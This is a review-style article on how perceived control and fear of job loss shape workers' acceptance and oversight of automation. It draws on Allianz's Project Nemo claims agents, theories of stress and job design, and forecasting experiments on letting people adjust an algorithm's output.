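# Perceived control and worker acceptance of automation that may replace them

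## What acceptance, perceived control and human oversight mean

Perceived control is a person's belief about how much power they have over something, here a machine or software that does part of their work. Psychologists, ergonomists and management researchers study it because it may help explain why workers take up some automated systems and fight others. The question matters more now that AI systems do office work such as handling insurance claims and some employers name AI as a reason for cutting jobs. A person still checks the output of many of these systems, so how that person feels about the system and how well they check it can also affect customers.

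### A claims handler and seven agents

Since July 2025, the German insurer Allianz has used a system called Project Nemo in Australia to process claims for food that spoils during a power cut, usually for less than 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes one claim, for 250 dollars' worth of food ruined after a storm. Seven AI agents, programs that carry out steps of a task without a person directing each one, process the claim. A planner starts the process and a "cyber" agent handles data security. Others check the customer's cover, look for a matching weather event, search for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. The last agent audits the process and writes a summary, which a human claims handler reads before deciding whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to final review. Such claims used to take days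 because claims teams gave priority to bigger losses.

*Actual control* is the handler's power to change what a system does or what happens to its output. *Perceived control* is the handler's belief about how much of that power they have, and it can be too low or too high. A handler may be free to overturn any recommendation and still feel unable to because a manager queries every disagreement. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, reports a similar experience. A recruiting director said that once the AI's recommendation appears, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A handler could also overestimate their control, for example by taking comfort in a "disagree" button whose results nobody reads.

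The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. In experiments, researchers measure it with ratings or with judgements of time, such as how long the gap between pressing a key and hearing a tone seemed. A handler who presses "pay" might feel strongly that they paid the customer but believe, on reflection, that they had little say in it. Researchers also distinguish *outcome control*, the power to change an algorithm's output, from *process control*, the power to shape how developers build it. Lowering a payment that Nemo proposes is outcome control, while helping to choose which facts the fraud agent should weigh would be process control.

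The right to refuse a payout gives the handler no say in whether the job will exist next year. In July 2026 the chief executive of Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance business, said that it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions across Europe. The company cited AI as a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). Allianz Partners is a different unit from the one that handles spoiled food, and its own Australian division has no plans to cut jobs, according to Wood (2026), *Allianz Partners Australia charts growth strategy as Europe cuts 1,800 jobs*. The handlers who work with Nemo may therefore be safe. But the European case shows that management holds the power over employment, although employees had some collective influence over the terms. Management negotiated for six months with works councils, which represent employees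 in many European companies, and the cuts will be made through severance agreements, early retirement and similar options.

### From manual work to full automation

How much control a worker keeps over a task depends partly on how far the employer automates it. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale, adapted from the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, that sorts arrangements by who decides and who acts. The claims-handling examples below are illustrations, except for the two that name Allianz's own operations.

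| Level | The person | The system | In claims handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Decides and acts | Has no part | A handler checks the policy, the weather record and the sum by hand |
| 2. Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | Software flags a possible fraud and the handler does the rest |
| 3. Consensual | Must approve before the result takes effect | Produces the work | Nemo's agents prepare the claim and a handler decides on payment |
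| 4. Monitored | Can veto | Decides and acts | The payment goes out unless a handler stops it |
| 5. Full automation | Has little or no part | Decides and acts | Allianz's software settles a simple German pet-insurance claim |

One company can operate at several levels at once. Allianz says Nemo does not make payout decisions automatically, yet fully automated processing covered 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In pet insurance, people see the cases the system is uncertain about. Nemo itself is hard to place on a single scale, because its agents gather and check the facts by themselves and leave only the decision to a human. An older framework by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues handles this better because it has separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Choudhuri and colleagues preferred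 the single scale because it let them compare very different tasks.

They used it to measure *acceptance*, which means willingness to use a system, either stated or shown in behaviour. They measured stated acceptance by asking developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, then coding the free-text answers for the highest level of automation each person would tolerate. Of 1,535 answers from 448 developers, 74% stopped at level 3 or below, 10% accepted level 4 and 16% accepted level 5. The person's sign-off is required at level 3 but becomes optional at level 4. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, and those who identified strongly with a task were less willing to make their approval optional. These are associations in a single survey at a company that is keen on AI, and what developers write in a questionnaire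 may differ from what they do under a deadline.

### From doing the work to approving it

By late 2026, AI agents did much more than suggest text. In a study presented that November, Lee and colleagues describe workplace systems that make lending decisions, allocate shifts, screen job candidates and recommend diagnoses. In insurance, Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covered a product for complex casualty claims that its vendor, CLARA Analytics, calls "an end-to-end AI workforce". The phrase is advertising, but it does reflect where the technology is heading. Lee and colleagues cite a scheme that ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A claims handler who once looked up the weather record and now reads a summary has moved most of the way from operator to observer.

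Some designers try to limit automation to proposals that a human must approve. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a system for deciding which business risks to insure. One agent drafts a decision, a critic challenges it, and the first agent revises it. A human underwriter then accepts, modifies or overrides the result before anything binds the insurer. Claims managers have voiced a similar preference, judging by the title of Davis (2026), *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*.

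Approval is useful only if the person approving can tell a good output from a bad one. *Meaningful human oversight* is oversight by someone with the information, ability, time, authority and motive to detect and correct a system's errors. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Nemo's handlers seem to have the authority, and Allianz reports that it trains employees to challenge the AI's recommendations and sends possible rejections to experienced staff. The handlers' information is a weaker point, because one of the agents under review produces the summary they read. Allianz's two accounts also don't say how many minutes a handler has for each claim or how often handlers overturn the agents, which would be better evidence of meaningful oversight than any statement of principle.

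The bank staff in Lee and colleagues' study were worse off because they had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. Some recalled bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters, where they thought the system had missed the circumstances, but it gave them few ways to record an exception. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for decisions that someone or something else made. Only five of the 16 interviewees worked in finance, so the study is evidence that the arrangement exists but offers little evidence of how common it is.

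Even a person with every advantage can check badly, in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, the weather agent might match a claim to a storm when the customer's form gives an address in a town that the storm missed. A handler who has the form open and pays the claim anyway shows automation bias. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the human alternative. If the fraud agent catches more fraud than handlers do, a handler who sees it make one mistake and goes back to searching by hand shows algorithm aversion.

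Whether distrust of AI counts as algorithm aversion depends on how well the AI performs. According to Claims Journal's *Glassdoor* (2026), 98% of the comments claims adjusters made about AI on the employer-review site Glassdoor between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. People choose whether to post there, so the figure is a poor guide to what the average adjuster thinks. It also doesn't prove algorithm aversion. One reviewer complained of spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI-generated mistakes, and if that is accurate, the distrust is sensible.

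### Resistance, autonomy and the threat to the job

*Resistance* means refusing, avoiding, working around or undermining a system. A crew member at a chain business told Lee and colleagues that staff follow an automated scheduling system for a while after someone comes to check on them, then drift back to what they did before. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) suggests that some resistance is more hostile, although any such share depends heavily on what the survey counts as sabotage.

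The crew member's complaint was partly about *job autonomy*, which is discretion over how, when and in what order one does one's work. The scheduling system assigned people to stations, and the same colleague always seemed to end up at the bar. Job autonomy and control over a system don't always go together. If a claims handler has the final word on every claim but software sets their order and pace, the handler has a good deal of actual control over outputs and very little autonomy in the working day.

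*Job insecurity* is a worker's perceived threat of losing a job or valued parts of it, together with powerlessness to prevent the loss. A handler who expects Nemo's successors to take over her claims, and who sees nothing she could do about it, is insecure even if no job cuts follow. Surveys often measure only one part of this definition. Fortune (2026) reported that 22% of more than 39,000 workers surveyed by ADP Research in 36 countries strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination. That question covers the threat but not the powerlessness. "Strongly agree" is also a high bar, so the other 78% do not necessarily fear losing their jobs.

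An event leads to fear through *appraisal*, a person's judgement of whether the event is a threat or an opportunity, and whether they can cope with it. Allianz is exploring the use of AI agents for travel delays and simple car claims. One claims handler might look forward to fewer dull files, while a first-year colleague who handles little else might expect her work to be automated next. Gallup found that workers in occupations where generative AI can do more of the tasks are more likely to fear displacement, but that two workers with similar exposure may still report different levels of concern. Employees who feel supported at work are less fearful, and Gallup attributes much of the difference to managers and the organisation. That is plausible, but well-run firms may also be less likely to cut jobs, in which case their employees are right to be less afraid.

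### Replacement or assistance

Whether a worker should feel threatened depends on what the automation is for. It substitutes for a worker when it takes over tasks and the employer then needs fewer people to do them. It assists a worker when it speeds up or improves work that the person still does. Allianz presents Nemo as assistance that frees handlers for complex or emotionally sensitive cases. By contrast, *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift*, published by the software vendor Otera, says that the agents at Allianz Partners carry out the process rather than help people with steps in it, and that people deal with exceptions. Otera has an interest in making its product sound powerful, and Allianz has an interest in making Nemo sound benign.

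The same tool can also substitute for one worker and assist another. Postings for entry-level claims adjusters have fallen by about half since early 2024, and Rodriguez (2026), in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, warns that without junior roles the industry will stop producing experienced adjusters. According to Claims Journal, Glassdoor reports a 15% fall for the whole American labour market and rising demand for senior adjusters. This is consistent with experienced staff using AI to do what juniors did, but does not prove it. Not every insurer is shrinking, either. According to a Claims Journal headline from September 2026, State Farm would add 3,000 claims jobs the next year.

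Workers often cannot tell in advance which of the two they face, mostly because it depends on what their employer decides. If a system halves the time per claim, the employer may not decide what to do with the saved hours until long after the launch. Employers also do not always explain their cuts. Sellers (2026), in *Allianz confirms hundreds of job cuts as AI reshapes insurance*, reports that Allianz declined to link its 650 job cuts in Britain in June 2025 to automation and blamed "market pressures". Reports of a plan for European cuts at Allianz Partners circulated from November 2025, but the chief executive did not confirm the cuts until the following July. For those eight months, employees had only rumour and the company's talk of "technological change" to go on.

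National figures don't help the individual much either. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* and found that the average respondent saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. They found no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs when they compared occupations with more and less exposure to the technology. Fear was higher among people who used AI for core parts of their occupation, such as programming, than among those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues infer that workers learn what AI can replace by watching it work. Workers can be right about what it can replace but still misjudge what their employer will do. But an average across the economy can hide a steep fall in one trade. According to the Glassdoor report,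 13,100 claims-adjuster jobs were lost in a year. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence on current effects as inconclusive.

### Two questions

Workers facing automation that may replace them want to know whether it will take their jobs, and usually nobody can say. In the meantime, employers and designers can readily change how much control workers feel they have over the system. Several psychological models predict that feeling more control raises acceptance. It is harder to tell whether this effect holds when people's own jobs are at stake, because most experiments on control used students or online participants who faced no such risk.

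The second question is whether feeling more control than they have makes people worse at catching a system's errors. A Nemo handler who believes she is the real decision-maker might read each summary more carefully because she feels responsible for the payment, or she might relax because she assumes she would have noticed anything wrong. To find out which, a researcher would have to measure how much control people feel, how much they have, and how many planted errors they find, all in the same people.

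## Theories of how control and job threat shape reactions to automation

Research on control and automation often draws on four theories that are older than today's AI systems: the transactional theory of stress, the job demand-control model, self-determination theory and the idea of perceived behavioural control. They define control differently, so they don't all predict the same reaction when a worker gets a say over a system that may replace them.

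### What is at stake and what one can do about it

In the transactional theory of stress, published by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman in 1984, an event is stressful only if the person facing it judges that something they care about is at stake and that coping will be hard. *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) calls the judgement of the stakes *primary appraisal* and the judgement of one's options for coping *secondary appraisal*. Secondary appraisal includes an estimate of how controllable the stressor is, according to Health Behavior and Health Education's *Transactional Model of Stress and Coping*. The person then copes, either by trying to change the situation or by managing their feelings about it, and reappraises the situation in light of what happens next.

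Suppose an insurer tells a claims handler that AI agents like those in Project Nemo will prepare her files from next month. If she is about to retire, she has little at stake. If she has a mortgage, she will wonder what she can do, and might ask to move to complex claims or look for work elsewhere. If she sees no such option, she can only manage her fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject.

Now the insurer lets her override the agents. The theory predicts less fear only if she believes the override helps with what she fears. Folkman raised this issue in a 1984 article on control and stress by asking, "Control over what?" The override gives the handler control over payouts but not over staffing, so it should ease her worries about unfair refusals but not about redundancy. But an appraisal can be mistaken, so she may also feel safer for no good reason.

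Folkman also examined how believing one has control can heighten a threat. That could happen if the handler thinks her record of catching errors will decide whether she keeps her job, because every file would then put her job at risk.

Evidence for the theory comes mostly from outside the workplace. Folkman and colleagues studied stressful encounters in the daily lives of adults living in the community and found that how people coped was strongly related to how they had appraised the encounter. This supports the theory's claim that appraisal shapes coping, but it doesn't show that changing a piece of software would alter what an office worker believes is at stake.

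*Demand/Control Model* (2011), an entry in the ILO's encyclopaedia of occupational health, criticises Lazarus and Folkman for advising people to reinterpret a situation so that it seems less threatening. This advice could harm workers if the source of the stress is real and needs to change. The entry presents a rival model and neglects the part of Lazarus and Folkman's theory that concerns changing the situation. Still, the criticism applies well to an interface that makes a handler feel in charge when she isn't, because the interface would encourage the reinterpretation without her noticing.

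### Demands and discretion

The rival model puts more weight on the jobs themselves than on how workers see them. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, proposed that mental strain grows as the demands of a job exceed the worker's *decision latitude*, which he defined as "potential control over his tasks and his conduct during the working day". His measure combined authority to make decisions with the chance to use skill, so it is somewhat broader than job autonomy.

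| | Low decision latitude | High decision latitude |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High-strain job: exhaustion and depression are most likely | Active job: the worker learns new ways of dealing with problems |
| **Low demands** | Passive job: activity and problem-solving decline | Low-strain job |

Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States. He left out women because housework complicated the link between their jobs and their mental health. Among the Americans, 43% of men in the top tenth for job strain reported relatively severe depression, compared with 17% in the bottom tenth. The Swedish figures were 30% and 11%. Swedish interviewers questioned the same men in 1968 and 1974, and those whose job strain rose tended to develop more symptoms. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because anxious people end up in bad jobs.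 However, Karasek found only moderate evidence that high demands and low latitude together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

The model predicts that an override will reduce the handler's strain only if it gives her real discretion. Karasek got about the same results when he replaced workers' own ratings of their discretion with ratings by occupational experts, and he concluded that his findings did not merely reflect perceived control. However, the experts had rated how much education an occupation required, which is a crude measure of control. If his conclusion is right, a "disagree" button whose results nobody reads should not reduce strain. The power to reject proposals and set her own pace should move the handler towards an active job, provided her employer doesn't double her files at the same time. The ILO Encyclopaedia counts fear of losing a job among the demands,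 so her extra discretion would have to make up for that too.

The model also implies that oversight can weaken regardless of how workers feel. A handler who only approves summaries may face few demands and have little discretion, which would make her job passive. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, workers in passive jobs gradually lose skills. After two years of approving summaries, she might still want to catch the agents' errors but no longer be able to recognise them.

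### The need for autonomy

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). People are more likely to find work motivating in itself when it meets these needs. Autonomy in this theory means acting from a sense of choice, so a worker can have it while following a strict procedure she agrees with, or lack it despite having many options.

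The theory therefore predicts that having a say over the agents will make the handler more willing to work with them if she experiences that say as her own choice. It should also make her feel competent if her corrections improve later results. But the agents do work she used to be good at, and their arrival may mean colleagues leave. Being able to override the agents does little about either problem. She could feel freer at her desk and still be less attached to the job than before.

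Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, connect these needs to overseeing AI. They ran four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants said they wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the process and contact with other overseers. These wishes fit self-determination theory well. But the task was a workshop exercise, and the grading system did not threaten the participants' jobs.

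*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion, such as when people find their own way instead of using a navigation app or pick individual stocks instead of using an automated adviser. If people want to choose for the sake of choosing, then some control over a system should make them more willing to use it, even when their choices don't improve the result. But ignoring a navigation app risks only a longer drive, so the examples don't show what someone would do if the app might take their job.

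### Being able to use a system

In models of technology acceptance, control usually means something narrower. The psychologist Icek Ajzen introduced *perceived behavioural control*, a person's belief about how easy or difficult doing something would be, in his theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people form an intention from this belief, their attitude to the behaviour and the social pressure they feel, and they act on the intention if they can.

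Information systems researchers combined this idea with Fred Davis's technology acceptance model, in which people adopt a system if they find it useful and easy to use. A later version by Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues includes "facilitating conditions", such as training and technical support. The handler has perceived behavioural control if she believes she has the time, skill and support to work with the agents, whether or not she can change what they produce. An override would raise her acceptance indirectly, by making the system easier to work with or by making it more useful because she could fix bad output.

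These models are a poor fit for automation that may replace its users, because their basic versions have no variable for that threat. They predict that the more useful a system is, the more people will want it. But a handler might not want the agents precisely because she agrees that they do most of her work quickly and well. The models also work better when people can choose whether to use the system. If the employer requires it, login counts are a poor measure of acceptance, and resistance is more likely to appear in workarounds, as with the staff who gradually moved away from their automated schedule.

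### Threat multiplied by powerlessness

Research on job insecurity puts the threat and the lack of control into a single score. Leonard Greenhalgh and Zehava Rosenblatt defined job insecurity in 1984 as "perceived powerlessness to maintain desired continuity in a threatened job situation". In 1989 Susan Ashford, Cynthia Lee and Philip Bobko turned the definition into a questionnaire and a formula:

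Job insecurity = [Σ (importance of each job feature × likelihood of losing it) + Σ (importance of each way of losing the job × its likelihood)] × powerlessness

Σ means add up over all the items. The part in square brackets is the perceived threat. *Job Insecurity Revisited* (Reisel and Banai, 2002) reports that the questionnaire has 17 items each for the importance and likelihood of losing job features, 10 items each for the job itself, and three for powerlessness. The powerlessness score multiplies the perceived threat, so a small change in those three items changes the whole score.

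In an invented example, a claims handler rates each item from 1 to 5. She rates the importance of keeping her job 5 and the likelihood of losing it 3, which multiply to 15. She rates the importance of deciding claims herself 4 and the likelihood of losing that 4, which multiply to 16. Her total threat score is 31. She rates her powerlessness 4, so her insecurity score is 31 × 4 = 124. Her employer then adds a slider for adjusting proposed payouts and a banner that reads "You decide". Her powerlessness rating falls to 3 and her insecurity score to 31 × 3 = 93, a quarter lower. The employer still plans to dismiss one handler in five, so her chance of dismissal is still 20%.

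The drop of a quarter depends partly on how the scale is numbered. If the powerlessness scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same answers would be 3 and 2, and the score would fall by a third. Ratings of this kind have no natural zero, so a percentage change in their product means little by itself. *Job Insecurity and the Changing Workplace* (Lee, Huang and Ashford, 2018), a review that shares two authors with the original questionnaire, reports a related criticism that researchers who use the formula assume the parts multiply when they ought to test whether they do. They could do this by entering threat, powerlessness and their product as separate predictors of, say, the intention to quit.

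The powerlessness items concern the handler's power to prevent the loss of her job or its features. A slider for payouts has no bearing on whether she loses the job, so a handler who reads the items literally would still answer 4. Her score falls only if control over the output makes her feel in control of her future. ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), in a separate entry, describes something similar, with workers sensing security either from a permanent post or from controlling the tasks they do. Lee, Huang and Ashford describe a study in which practices such as sharing information and including employees in decisions increased employees' perceived control, which could reduce insecurity. But employees who take part in decisions may gain real influence over their jobs, so this isn't evidence that a slider would have the same effect. *Hoping for the Best, Preparing for the Worst* (Godollei, 2022) tests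 more directly whether control at work weakens the link between believing that technology can do one's job and feeling insecure.

Some researchers would drop powerlessness from the measure. Reisel and Banai propose adding perceived threat to worry instead, arguing that a person can see a threat without being troubled by it. By their formula, the slider would make the handler less insecure only if it made her worry less or lowered her estimate of the threat. Lee, Bobko and Chen compared the parts of the 1989 questionnaire in China and the United States and concluded, in *Investigation of the multidimensional model of job insecurity*, that dropping powerlessness would be premature. The choice matters for studies of automation because the slider might appear to make a job more secure on the full questionnaire but have no effect on one without powerlessness.

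Workers can feel secure even when their jobs are in danger. Reisel and Banai describe a case study by Jean Hartley, who interviewed unionised line workers at a firm that would dissolve within 18 months. She found that 37% felt little or very little insecurity. They may not have known what was coming, or they may have expected to find other work easily. Lee, Huang and Ashford cite research in which workers who were unsure about their jobs had lower well-being than workers who knew they would lose theirs, apparently because the second group could start looking for another job. An interface that calms a handler without changing her prospects might therefore harm her by delaying her job search.

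### Reassurance or responsibility

None of the four theories directly predicts how well a person will check an AI system's work, but they lend support to opposite predictions. The reassurance prediction is that people who feel in control check less. It resembles the transactional theory, in which people feel less threatened by what they think they can handle. The responsibility prediction is that people who feel in control also feel answerable for the result, and so check more. Self-determination theory supports this prediction, since people put more effort into work they experience as chosen. The link between accountability and reluctance to delegate among Microsoft developers is also consistent with it, though willingness to delegate is not the same as careful checking.

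The reassurance prediction depends on a chain of four links, and each one could fail.

| Link | How to test it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The interface raises felt control | Give people the same actual control through two interfaces and ask how much control they have | People notice that the change is cosmetic |
| Felt control raises confidence and use | Ask how sure people are of the result and record how often they accept the system's proposals | People feel responsible and become more doubtful |
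| Confidence reduces checking | Record the time spent on each file and the documents opened | People follow a fixed routine however confident they are |
| Less checking means fewer errors caught | Plant errors and count how many people correct | The checks that people skip would have found nothing |

Experiments on the sense of agency mostly concern the first link, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the whole chain. Even if every link holds, the effect on errors can be tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that a change of one standard deviation in each quantity shifts the next by 0.3 standard deviations. In a simple linear chain of four links, the effects multiply to about 0.008 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), which no ordinary experiment would detect. A study that finds no effect of an interface on errors therefore can't show that the earlier links are false, and a large effect on felt control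 is little evidence about errors.

The responsibility prediction has the same first link, but felt control then makes the reviewer feel responsible, so she checks more and catches more errors if she has the information to recognise them. An agent's own summary may not give her that information.

Both processes could operate in the same person and cancel out. If so, the balance probably depends on whether the reviewer is held accountable for mistakes. A researcher could test this by telling half the participants that someone will trace errors to them. If feeling in control makes that group check more and the other group check less, both predictions are partly right.

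### What fear for the job may do to a reviewer

Meaningful human oversight requires reviewers who want to find errors, and fear of replacement could also weaken or distort that motive in several ways. The predictions below come from research on insecure employees in general, not from studies of people who check AI.

A handler who fears losing her job might over-correct the agents' output to show that they still need her. Lee, Huang and Ashford describe employees who feel insecure in their jobs and try to make a better impression on their supervisors. Corrections leave a record, whereas a careful check that finds nothing looks the same as no check, so the handler has a reason to make changes. She would probably catch more real errors, but she would also spoil some correct results.

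She might instead approve everything to stay out of trouble. Sunstein and Gaffe describe an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid suffering personally for a wrong one. Similarly, the handler would be responsible for a mistaken override but could blame the agents for a mistake of theirs that she approved. Insecure employees also sometimes pretend to share their organisation's values, according to Lee, Huang and Ashford. At a company that is proud of its AI, a handler who overrides it often could look like an opponent of it. A more hostile reviewer might let errors through in the hope that the system fails publicly.

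Fear of losing her job could also make a handler work faster. Lee, Huang and Ashford report experiments by Tahira Probst and colleagues in which the threat of layoffs raised people's productivity but made them do worse on a creative problem-solving task. A handler under that threat might clear more files but miss unusual errors, which take some imagination to spot.

A worker's reaction may depend on how frightened she is. In another study that Lee, Huang and Ashford describe, employees did less beyond their formal duties as job insecurity rose from low to medium, then did more as it rose further, apparently to improve their chances of keeping their jobs. If reviewing follows the same curve, moderately worried reviewers would check least, and very worried ones would check more, but mainly where a manager could see it. If a researcher counted only corrections, the handler who over-corrects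 would rank as the best reviewer, so a fair test has to count missed errors and correct results that reviewers change.

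## Experiments that let people adjust an algorithm's output

The most direct way to give people control over an algorithm is to let them change its answer. Several research teams have tested whether this makes people more willing to use the algorithm, mostly with forecasting tasks that take under an hour. The best-known of these experiments are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016).

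The experiments grew out of the researchers' own earlier work, in which most participants who knew nothing about an algorithm's record were happy to rely on it. Those who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the algorithm beat the human. One explanation, which the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1986, is that people expect an algorithm to err but believe a human could get everything right. If so, people should find an algorithm more attractive when they can correct its mistakes.

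### Forecasting students' test scores

In the first experiment, 288 people at a university laboratory, 22 years old on average, estimated the percentiles that 20 real high school seniors had reached on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of those who took the test. Participants had nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

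Participants received $10 for an hour of experiments, including 20 minutes for this one, and could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. The full bonus required an average error of 5 percentiles or less. It fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, and anyone with an average error above 25 received no bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions.

| Condition | What participants could do | Share who chose the model |
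|---|---|---|
| Can't change | Use all the model's forecasts as they stood, or only their own | 32% |
| Adjust by 10 | Use the model and move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or use only their own | 76% |
| Change 10 | Use the model and overrule up to 10 of its 20 forecasts, or use only their own | 73% |
| Use freely | See each of the model's forecasts and enter any number | No choice to make |

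In these experiments, acceptance means a single choice that people made before their first forecast, with a few dollars at stake. Those who rejected the model never saw its forecasts.

People who chose an adjustable model changed its forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and those in the "use freely" condition moved it by 8.2. People in the "can't change" condition, who forecast without seeing the model's numbers, ended up 18.7 percentiles away from them on average. So seeing the model's number first pulled people's estimates towards it, even when they were free to ignore it.

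### How little control is enough

The second experiment tested how much control people needed. The researchers recruited 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered them $1 plus a bonus of up to 50 cents. Among those who could not change the model, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. The differences among the three limits were not statistically significant.

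A limit of 2 percentiles on adjustments to the model's forecasts gives people almost no power over the result. If the model erred by its usual 17.5 percentiles and a participant moved every forecast the full 2 in the right direction, her average error would fall to 15.5 at best, and she would earn the same 20-cent bonus as if she had left the model alone. With a limit of 10, she could in principle have cut her error to 7.5 and doubled her bonus. Yet about as many participants chose to use the model with the smaller limit as with the larger one. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome but not necessarily more control.

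If this holds at work, an employer could increase staff use of a system as much by letting them make trivial changes as by giving them real authority over it. An outsider could therefore learn little from high uptake about how much power the staff have.

The evidence that people were insensitive to how far they could adjust the forecasts is limited. Failing to find a difference between 68% and 71% doesn't prove that none exists, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been slightly sensitive to the size of the allowed adjustment. They tested no limits below 2 percentiles or above 10, and they didn't ask participants how much control they felt they had. They reasonably interpret the choices as a desire for control, but some participants may have overestimated how much difference a 2-percentile adjustment could make.

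Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a supplementary study with 2,014 people, the researchers offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's. When participants could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share choosing the other person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the algorithm's rose from 46% to 69%. People seem to prefer advice they can alter, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm, so this preference alone is not a sign of hostility to automation.

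### Why the forecasts improved

Participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't. The improvement came from more people using the model, which was more accurate than they were, and not from people catching its mistakes.

In the third experiment, described below, people who relied on their own forecasts in the final round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. In the second experiment, letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who used it from 47% to about 70%. By a rough calculation, if 23 people in every 100 switch from an error of 24.5 to one of 18.2, the average error falls by about 1.4 percentiles, even without any adjustments to the model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues say that participants often made the forecasts worse by adjusting them, but they accept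 this because it gets people to use the model.

A tight limit on adjustments works well in this setting because the model forecasts better than the participants and has the same information, so the limit keeps them close to a good forecast. But it also prevents large corrections when the model is badly wrong. If an insurer let its claims handlers change an AI-proposed payout by up to 5%, a handler who noticed that the system had matched a claim to the wrong storm could do almost nothing about it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. Human oversight exists largely for such cases. Uptake can also increase while accuracy falls, as Sele and Chugunova found in an experiment on keeping a human in the loop.

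### Ten forecasts under a fixed rule

In the first two experiments, people chose whether to use the model before they had any experience with it. The third experiment, with 818 people on Mechanical Turk, first assigned each person a method to use for ten students. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Participants then rated the method, learned how far off their forecasts had been, and chose a method for ten more students.

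People who had to use the model unchanged were less satisfied than people who could adjust it. Those with a limit of 10 were about as satisfied as those with no limit. Confidence in the method differed much less between people who could adjust the model and people who couldn't, and the difference was not significant. In this first round, the model was more accurate on its own than when people could adjust it freely.

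For the second round, more than 80% of participants in every condition chose to use the model, mostly by combining it with their own judgement. Those who had been able to adjust the model earlier were more likely to choose to use it with no adjustments (30%) than those who had been forced to use it unchanged (12%).

This fits the reassurance prediction, in which feeling in control makes people trust a system more and check it less. Participants who could adjust the model also rated its accuracy more highly relative to their own. But they had made forecasts themselves and seen how far off those forecasts were, whereas people who had to use the model unchanged had only watched it. The researchers note that this lack of feedback may have made the second group think better of their own judgement. Relying on the model was also sensible, because it was more accurate than most participants. The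 experiment included no errors that a careful person could have spotted from the evidence, so it can't show whether greater trust would have made participants miss one.

The second round also gives the best evidence for limits. People who chose to adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, against 20.3 for those who chose to adjust them freely. Participants picked their own methods, so the two groups could have differed in skill. But in this round the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall.

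### Bike rentals and an open model

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the design with a different task. They asked 280 people on Prolific, another site for paid online studies, to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, using the weather, the time and the type of day. The average was 190 bikes an hour, and the model was off by about 80. Participants could earn up to £5 for accuracy.

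Of the 180 people who faced a choice, 73.9% chose the model when they could adjust it by up to 50 bikes, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. These results closely match those of the online experiment with test scores. Across these two studies and the supplementary one, 68% to 76% of people chose an adjustable algorithm, while 32% to 51% chose a fixed one. Control had the largest effect in the laboratory, where people were least willing to accept a fixed model. The online effects were about half as large.

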